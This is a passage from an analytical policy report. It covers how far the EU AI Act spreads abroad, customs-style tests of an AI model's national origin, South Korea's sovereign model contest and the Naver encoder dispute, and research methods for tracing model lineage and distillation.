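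| Subject | Prediction in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Companies will apply some duties worldwide | The duties do not apply yet |
| General-purpose models | Some spread is possible, especially if the EU adds duties for them | The EU added duties, which it began enforcing in August 2026 |
| Telling users that a chatbot is an AI | A modest chance of worldwide labels | The duty has applied since August 2026, so there is little to measure yet |
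| Copying by other governments | Likely for parts of the Act, but much less likely for the US federal government | Some borrowing and few close copies; US federal policy has moved towards deregulation |

Brookings was more confident than Siegmann and Anderljung that chatbot labels would spread to other markets. It expected most websites to show the labels everywhere, since adding a line of text is trivial. It thought apps might differ, because companies often already make separate ones for each country.

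#### What citing the AI Act proves

Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* describes a 2026 Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of the companies that cited the AI Act in their disclosures, 47 per cent were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation presents this as a visible but not yet "broad-based" Brussels effect.

The 47 per cent is a share of a small group. Only 13 per cent of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 per cent of those cited the Act. The number of companies outside the EU that cited it was therefore about

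$2973\times0.13\times0.53\times0.47\approx96$

which is 3 per cent of the sample. About 34 of these were American.

A foreign headquarters also doesn't show that a company cited the Act voluntarily. Hajdari opens the article by saying that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also explains that it covers foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU. Many of the 96 companies probably have European customers and are preparing to obey the law. De facto spread would require them to treat their other customers the same way, and the analysis doesn't show whether they do.

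A company can also cite the Act without changing its products. The data come from public disclosures and a company survey, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, so they show more about what companies write than about what they do. Foreign companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight, but this may be because companies that write thorough disclosures are more careful in general. Thomson Reuters reports that 72 per cent of companies in the whole dataset carried out no assessment of their AI's impact. To find out whether the Act changes products sold elsewhere, researchers would have to compare the same company's product in Europe and in other markets, as Yu and colleagues did with websites.

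#### Training-data summaries and delayed releases

One documentation duty in the AI Act reaches other markets almost automatically. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and once a summary is online, people outside the EU can use it too. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that some of these summaries contain little information. Most got a C for transparency and a lower grade for usefulness, and no developer listed the websites it had collected text from. Only one summary came from a Chinese company, MiniMax. Officials in our imaginary country could read all 39 and still not know which newspaper articles about the country's founder were used to train a chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that developers of large models became less transparent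 in 2025, the year the duty first applied.

Developers can also keep a model out of the strict market for a while instead of choosing between one version and two. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, though the EU could not yet enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

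These delays show that developers will treat Europe as a separate market when a rule is expensive or unclear. But delays have become rarer, and no public release came late to the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that developers may have learned to comply and that regulators may have made the rules clearer.

#### The postponement of July 2026

The EU has delayed the duties that Siegmann and Anderljung thought most likely to spread. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which also banned nudification apps, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It gives developers of high-risk systems for uses such as hiring and credit until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, the deadline is 2 August 2028.

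Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), written before the amendment passed, argued that postponement would weaken the EU's power to set standards. This is plausible for two reasons. A company that has not yet built a compliant version cannot sell that version elsewhere. A government that wants to see such a law in operation can look at South Korea's, which took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's main high-risk duties will apply.

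The delay could also help the EU in the long run. eTrade for all describes the problem as unready infrastructure. If the EU uses the time to finish the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, other governments will have a more practical law to copy. The amendment is only four months old, so nobody can yet measure which effect is stronger. The amendment also left in force the duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for chatbots.

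### Which governments have copied the AI Act

The GDPR influenced privacy laws in many countries, including Brazil. The AI Act has had fewer imitators so far. In 2025 CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that Peru's AI laws followed the EU's approach and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. But the Canadian bill had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended that January, and Brazil's had passed only the Senate. Norway was adopting the Act, as it does with many EU laws. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand had chosen lighter approaches.

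The number of laws that copy the EU's AI Act depends on how much similarity qualifies as copying. South Korea's law uses the EU's language of risk and transparency, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, while fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or more. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, mentions a Colorado law that American lawyers describe as influenced by the EU, and notes that China has largely taken its own approach. These counts are more than a year old, and governments have kept legislating since. But more AI laws don't necessarily mean more copies of the EU's, because governments facing the same problem may reach similar solutions independently.

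CEPA attributes the weak response to the Act's complexity, its high costs before a product goes on sale, and its arrival before international talks had settled much. Almada points out that many countries lack the experts to run such a system. He also expects some governments to avoid the EU's model because they want their own rules. This last reason is likely to matter a lot to a government already worried about foreign values.

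### Copying a law without its values

Even where the AI Act spreads, European values may not spread with it. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarises this argument, made by the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu. The Act is supposed to protect fundamental rights, but its method comes from product-safety law. That method works well for a lift, because engineers can estimate how likely a cable is to break and how many people would be hurt. It is much less suited to deciding whether an algorithm has treated an asylum seeker with dignity. Countries that copy the Act may copy the paperwork and still protect rights poorly. Almada and Radu fear that the Act's success abroad could even undermine those rights, perhaps because companies and officials would treat a completed safety file as proof that nothing was wrong.

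China's 2021 privacy law borrows the GDPR's method but not all of its purpose. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, it gives people GDPR-like protection against private companies but none against the state. A European who sees privacy partly as a defence against the state would say that the law leaves out the most important protection.

This is fairly good news for our imaginary country, which could borrow the AI Act's definitions, record-keeping duty and test for "reasonable" safeguards, and apply them to a value that few Europeans share. Developers would already know the procedures, so the law would cost them less to follow. But if the country used the procedures to ban insulting its founder, the EU could hardly count that as a success for European values.

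Crum instead views the AI Act's influence through what the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call experimentalist governance, in which no government sets the rules for the others. Each pursues broad shared goals with its own methods, watches the others, and copies whatever seems to work in its circumstances. Policies may become more alike over time, or stay different where societies differ. Crum thinks this suits AI because nobody yet knows which rules work, and because the Act consists largely of procedures whose details the EU is still working out.

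This approach suits culturally specific values better than the Brussels effect does, since a country can learn how to test a chatbot without accepting anyone else's list of forbidden answers. A democracy with an insult law, for instance, would find it useful to pair questions a chatbot should refuse with questions it should answer, as China does. But the approach requires some agreement on goals, which governments do not always have. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China and all the EU's members signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Governments would also have to publish their methods and results so that others could learn from them, and China still keeps part of its test secret.

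## Whether a model's origin can be established

A rule based on a model's origin is useful only if officials can determine that origin. Customs officers already do this for goods, including those made in several countries. For example, a Vietnamese factory may sew shirts from Indian cloth woven from American cotton. Customs law has several tests for such cases, and a hypothetical model shows how they might work for AI.

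Heron is a hypothetical model. A Chinese company trained the base model and published its weights. An American company then fine-tuned it into a chatbot, using 5 per cent as much computing power as the original training. Some of the fine-tuning examples were outputs of another American model. A German company now runs Heron on computers in Frankfurt and sells access to it in our imaginary country. The country's government wants to know whether Heron is Chinese, American or German.

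### How customs law assigns origin

The simplest category is "wholly obtained" goods, such as ores mined, crops grown, or animals born and raised in a single country. Heron doesn't qualify because its base model was trained on text written all over the world, and hardly any other large language model would qualify either. Russia's demand that a sovereign model have only Russian-made components resembles the requirement for this category.

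To determine the origin of goods made in several countries, officials have to find where the last substantial transformation took place. American courts ask whether the work produced a new article with a different name, character or use. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the brewer Anheuser-Busch had not produced a new article when it cleaned and chemically treated corks imported from Spain to make them suitable for bottled beer.

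Heron is probably American under this test. The Chinese base model could only continue text, and the American company turned it into an assistant with a new name and a new use. The case for calling Heron American would be weaker if the company had started from a finished Chinese chatbot and only improved its programming skills.

Because this test leaves so much to judgement, many governments prefer more mechanical ones. Customs offices nearly everywhere use the same list of codes for goods, in which the first four digits are the "heading". Under the change-of-heading test, bread (heading 19.05) baked in Italy from Canadian flour (11.01) is Italian because its heading differs from the flour's. The list has no heading for AI models. Software on a disc or memory stick comes under 85.23, along with other recorded media, and a download has no code. If the companies sent the base and then Heron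 across borders on drives, both would have the same heading, so Heron would still be Chinese despite the American work. If they sent downloads, the test would not determine an origin.

Another test measures how much of a product's value a country added:

$\text{share}=\dfrac{\text{price}-\text{value of foreign materials}}{\text{price}}$

The trade agreement among Southeast Asian countries generally requires 40 per cent regional content. Suppose the German company paid $10 million for Heron. The American company got the base for free, so its foreign materials cost nothing and Heron is 100 per cent American. But if officials value the base at what the Chinese company spent on training it, say $8 million, the American share is only 20 per cent. For a model built on open weights, the result depends mostly on how officials value a base that was free.

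Finally, a rule can name the process that decides origin, such as sewing for clothes. In rulings on government purchases, American customs officials have generally treated software as coming from the country where developers compile the source code into a working program, even if programmers elsewhere wrote the code. It isn't clear which step in making a model corresponds to compiling. It could be pre-training, which turns text into a working model, or the last round of training.

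| Test | Heron's origin |
|---|---|
| Wholly obtained | No single country |
| New name, character or use | Probably the United States |
| Change of tariff heading | China on a drive, no answer for a download |
| 40 per cent of value added | The United States if the base counts as free, but not if it counts at cost |
| Named process: pre-training | China |
| Named process: last round of training | The United States |
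| Nationality of the company that supplies the service | Germany |

Governments settle such disagreements in customs law by choosing a test for each product in advance. Our imaginary country could do the same for AI, but companies would then have a reason to move whichever step the test depended on. EU customs law lets officials ignore work that a company moved to another country mainly to avoid a trade measure. After the EU raised duties on American motorcycles in 2018, Harley-Davidson announced that it would make its motorcycles for Europe outside the United States, and it chose Thailand. In 2024, the EU's highest court upheld the European Commission's refusal to treat them as Thai. The company had explained its motive in a stock-market filing, which made the case easier to prove. An American company that fine-tuned a Chinese model to get round a ban would probably not disclose its motive.

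### The European one-third guideline

The EU has a related problem under its AI Act, because it has to decide who is responsible for a model that one company made and another altered. According to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification, so it has to summarise the training data it added, for example, but not the data used for the original.

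Suppose Heron's base took $6\times10^{24}$ calculations to train. The threshold is a third of that, or $2\times10^{24}$. The American company used 5 per cent of the base's total, or $3\times10^{23}$, so it doesn't become a provider of the model, although it may have other duties as the maker of a chatbot.

If a company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. For a model of this size, that is a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3\times10^{22}$. The American company's fine-tuning took nine times that amount, so the same work would make it a provider just because the Chinese company kept the original's computing total secret.

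The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means. When the Commission published them, it expected few modifications to reach the threshold, and it kept the option of changing the threshold later. The July 2026 amendment kept the duties the guidelines interpret, which apply to general-purpose models. A government looking for a ready-made test of a model's nationality could easily borrow the threshold, though the Commission never meant it for that purpose.

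### South Korea's contest for a domestic model

South Korea has had to decide which models count as domestic because its government is funding them. In 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT began a contest that gives teams computing power, data and money for engineers. The aim is a Korean model that reaches 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*. The government wanted to be prepared if American or Chinese companies suddenly raised prices or withdrew licences, as The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* explains. In its call for proposals, the ministry asked for a model that was developed in Korea from design to pre-training, rather than adapted from a foreign one, and that raised no licensing problems with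 other companies.

In August 2025 the ministry picked five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, NC AI and Naver Cloud. They presented their models on 30 December. Two days later, the head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage showed its evidence in public, and the accuser apologised.

The accusation against Naver Cloud was more serious. Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine, and its team was the only one to present a model that handled images, video and sound as well as text. The model used a vision encoder, which turns images into signals a language model can work with. AJP reports that the encoder's weights were 99.5 per cent similar to those of the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen.

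Naver admitted using the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and the language model, which it had developed itself, to a brain. It said it had its own vision technology but had chosen Alibaba's for compatibility and efficiency, and could switch later. Critics replied that the encoder also selects which parts of a picture are important, so it does some of the brain's work. The encoder made up about 12 per cent of the model's parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*.

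#### The decision of January 2026

On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. NC AI failed on its scores. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that Naver would have advanced if only scores had counted.

The ministry judged originality by three tests, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The technical test required a team to train its model from scratch. The policy test required that outside licences not limit Korea's control of the model. The ethical test required the team to be open about what it had borrowed and to respect open-source licences. Naver's licence was acceptable, but its model failed the technical test. Evaluators also criticised Upstage and SK Telecom for how they had credited open-source work, but the ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming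 that did not disqualify them.

Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who announced the results, said that teams could use open-source components if they cleared the weights and retrained them on data they had obtained themselves. A team could therefore copy the design of Alibaba's encoder but not use its trained weights. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) quotes him as saying that teams should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

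#### Whether the guidelines had said so

Some people in the industry told AJP that the ministry's July 2025 guidelines required domestic design and pre-training but did not explicitly rule out all external components. About a week before the decision, a ministry official said the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. But after the decision, Ryu said the guidelines had contained relevant wording and examples, and that officials had explained the requirement at information sessions. He added that Naver had not asked about the encoder beforehand, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Naver sent an explanation after the controversy began, but the ministry did not count it because the evaluation was already under way.

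The ministry probably had the better reading of its own text. If the encoder is part of the model, somebody outside Korea pre-trained part of it. Choi Byungho of Korea University also thought the model was unlikely to qualify on a strict reading. But the requirement to reset every borrowed weight is much more specific than the wording newspapers quoted from the call, and Naver could reasonably have seen the encoder as a tool.

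The ministry and Naver may have disagreed about whether Naver had trained the weights further. The ministry said that Naver had used them in a "frozen" state, without further training. But Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), describes a vision encoder that "remains unfrozen throughout training" so that it could learn to recognise Korean landmarks and read Korean script. The ministry may have been referring to a related Naver model, because it also objected to an audio encoder, and the model in the report works only with text, images and video. A similarity of 99.5 per cent doesn't settle the question, since fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, but in either case Naver had not reset the weights.

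#### After the decision

Naver accepted the result and did not reapply. By June 2026 it had built its own vision encoder, which *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (NAVER, 2026) presents as a component for military AI.

The ministry softened its tone in late January, when a senior official said that teams could use open models from abroad if they showed that they could develop AI themselves, for instance with training records. An industry representative said in The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy* that all five original teams seemed to have started from Chinese architectures. The reset rule allows this because an architecture is a design that contains nothing learned in training.

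The start-up Motif Technologies filled the vacant place. In August the ministry checked the four remaining teams against minimum standards for independence and eliminated Motif, although it scored highest on the global benchmark, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remain, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. A separate 4.7 trillion won (over $3 billion) programme for more advanced models is due to start in March 2027, according to Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). It isn't clear how the government will divide the work between the two programmes.

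### Comparing weights

The accusations against Upstage and Naver both relied on comparing weights, and the one against Upstage was wrong. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the accuser had found 96.8 per cent similarity in the model's LayerNorm parameters, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a steady range. Upstage's chief executive replied that these parameters make up about 0.0004 per cent of the model and tend to look alike even in unrelated models, Digital Today reports.

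The measure was cosine similarity, which Haslett and colleagues used on survey answers. LayerNorm parameters are often all positive and fairly close together, so even unrelated lists can score close to 1. Take (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0, 1.1). Their cosine similarity is

$\dfrac{0.9+1.1+0.99}{3.02}\approx0.99$

which looks like proof of copying. But if we subtract each list's average, 1.0, they become (0, 0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0, 0.1), and the similarity is −0.5. The weights of a vision encoder are mostly scattered on both sides of zero, so those of two unrelated encoders would normally have a similarity close to 0. A figure of 99.5 per cent is therefore strong evidence there.

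*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers a more careful method. It first assumes that two models are unrelated, meaning that their training began from separate sets of random numbers. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so if the assumption is true, shuffling one model's units should not make it less similar to the other model. A tester makes many shuffled copies and checks how often they match the other model as well as the original does. If the models are unrelated, the original has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching better than all of 999 shuffled copies. The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and found every related pair. A variant of the method can find a single borrowed component, such as an encoder.

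This kind of test works even after a lot of fine-tuning, but the tester needs the weights of both models. Officials could use it on Heron only if the American company or the German host gave them a copy. The exact probabilities also depend on assumptions about training, which a company could violate to hide its model's ancestry. The researchers have another test for that situation, but it lacks the same mathematical guarantee.

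### Comparing answers

Officials usually have access only to a hosted chatbot's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave the same random prompts to a suspected descendant, its supposed parent and several unrelated models, and counted how often the suspected descendant's next token matched each of the others'. They concluded that it was a descendant if it matched the supposed parent significantly more often than it matched any unrelated model. In tests on more than 600 small models, the method found 80 to 90 per cent of the related pairs, and 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs it identified as related were correct.

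Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, test whether one model derives from another by looking for shared mistakes. The same odd error is better evidence of copying than the same right answer, and scholars use copying errors to work out which medieval manuscript came from which. Zhang and colleagues choose 40 multiple-choice questions that the older model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way. They put these to the suspected derivative with the options in different orders and count how many of its answers match the older model's.

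In one example, the older model was Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. A model fine-tuned from it made the same choice on 39 of the 40 questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers classed as unrelated, did so on only 10. Both tested models come from the same Chinese company, so a lineage test can distinguish models that any test of national origin would treat the same.

Across 770 pairs, the method found 87.8 per cent of the related ones and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. Four older methods, including the one by Nikolić and colleagues, found between 7 and 19 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. Much of that difference came from question format. When all the models received plain text, the best of the older methods found 81.6 per cent.

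Even a 1 per cent rate of false alarms is a problem if few models descend from a banned one. Suppose officials screen 1,000 chatbots, 20 of which do. The test would find about 18 of those 20 but also flag about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of the accused companies would have done nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the only basis for enforcement. They also assume that nobody has tried to evade the test, for example by training a model to answer the kind of question it uses differently.

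### When one model learns from another

Heron also learned from a second American model, which is harder to establish because in distillation the student copies the teacher's behaviour but can have entirely different weights. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) separates the question of which model supplied a model's parameters from the question of which one generated its training examples, which people often merge. One earlier method it reviews always picks a teacher from a list of candidates, with no built-in way to return "none of these". That method would be a poor tool for a regulator because it would accuse one of the candidates even when none of them was the teacher.

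*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that it is "quite difficult" to tell from a model alone whether it learned from a teacher. It is much easier if the tester also has an earlier version of the model and can measure how much more the new version favours each candidate teacher's writing than the old one did. This method identified the right teacher with near-perfect accuracy. It might work for Heron, because the Chinese company published the base. It would not help if a model's earlier versions were secret or its teacher were not among the candidates.

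A student model's origin is harder to trace when it has several teachers. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) distinguished "to some extent" between students that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 and those that had learned from an open OpenAI model, but only partly separated the influence of several teachers on the same student.

A developer can watermark its model, adding a hidden statistical pattern to everything it writes. Models trained on that writing can pick up the pattern. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama on the writing of watermarked models and detected the pattern in 79 to 81 per cent of its texts, compared with a little over 1 per cent when the training text had no watermark. A regulator could be fairly confident of a model's origin after checking a few dozen texts. But the original developer has to add the watermark before anyone copies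 its model, and may not want to help a foreign government find the models derived from it.

Distillation also crosses borders in both directions. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it acknowledged that the web text it used contained answers written by AI. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train Meta's Llama, creating the smaller model that CrowdStrike later tested. If OpenAI was right, that smaller model has American weights and was trained on the answers of a Chinese model, which had itself been trained on an American model's outputs. The smaller model could reasonably be classified as either American or Chinese.

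### What the tests have to do with values

These tests usually miss what matters to a government worried about how a model portrays its founder. Customs tests identify where people did valuable work. The European threshold measures computing power, which is a poor guide because changing a model's values can take very little of it. Naseh and colleagues found that thirty examples were enough to teach a small model a taboo about Taiwan. The American company's 5 per cent could easily have changed everything Heron writes about the founder. A long course of extra training in mathematics, on the other hand, could exceed the one-third threshold and leave Heron's attitude to the founder largely unchanged.

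South Korea's rule is better suited to the ministry's aim of giving Korean companies experience of training a model from the start, because a company that borrows finished weights misses some of that experience. The rule is less suited to the other aim, avoiding dependence on foreign suppliers. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University told Digital Today that what matters is the right to modify and operate a model independently. Naver largely had that right, because Alibaba had released the encoder under a licence that allows free use and modification. Some critics worried that Alibaba might change the licence, but its standard terms are irrevocable, so a change should affect only later versions.

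If the rule that eliminated Naver had been meant to protect values, it would have targeted the wrong component, because an encoder that turns photographs into signals probably has little effect on what a chatbot writes about history. Naver's technical report mentions another Chinese component that might matter more, a small Qwen model that Naver fine-tuned to grade whether Korean documents were good enough for training. The grader influenced what the Korean model was trained on, but the finished product contains none of its weights, so the ministry's stated reasons for eliminating Naver did not cover it. Naver trained the grader on examples it had selected, so the Chinese influence may have been slight, but a government that cared about values would still want to ask about it.

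The test for a new name, character or use gives the most plausible answer for Heron, since the American company's fine-tuning probably set most of Heron's values. But the test gives this answer partly by luck. If the company had trained Heron only to follow instructions about spreadsheets, Heron might still have had a new name and use while keeping whatever the Chinese base model had learned about the founder.

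Lineage tests are more useful for deciding which models to question closely about the founder. But because subliminal learning can pass a teacher model's traits to its student, officials would also need to know which models taught Heron, and the tests may not identify them.

Asking the developer is probably the practical way to establish a model's origin. Importers already declare where their goods come from, and customs officers check some of the declarations. The American company could similarly declare Heron's base, its teachers and any models that selected its training data. Officials could check part of this by comparing Heron with the published base, and they could ask for training records, as the Korean evaluators did. The Korean teams had a strong reason to cooperate because they wanted the government's money, whereas a company that expects a ban if it names a certain teacher has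 a strong incentive to leave that teacher out.
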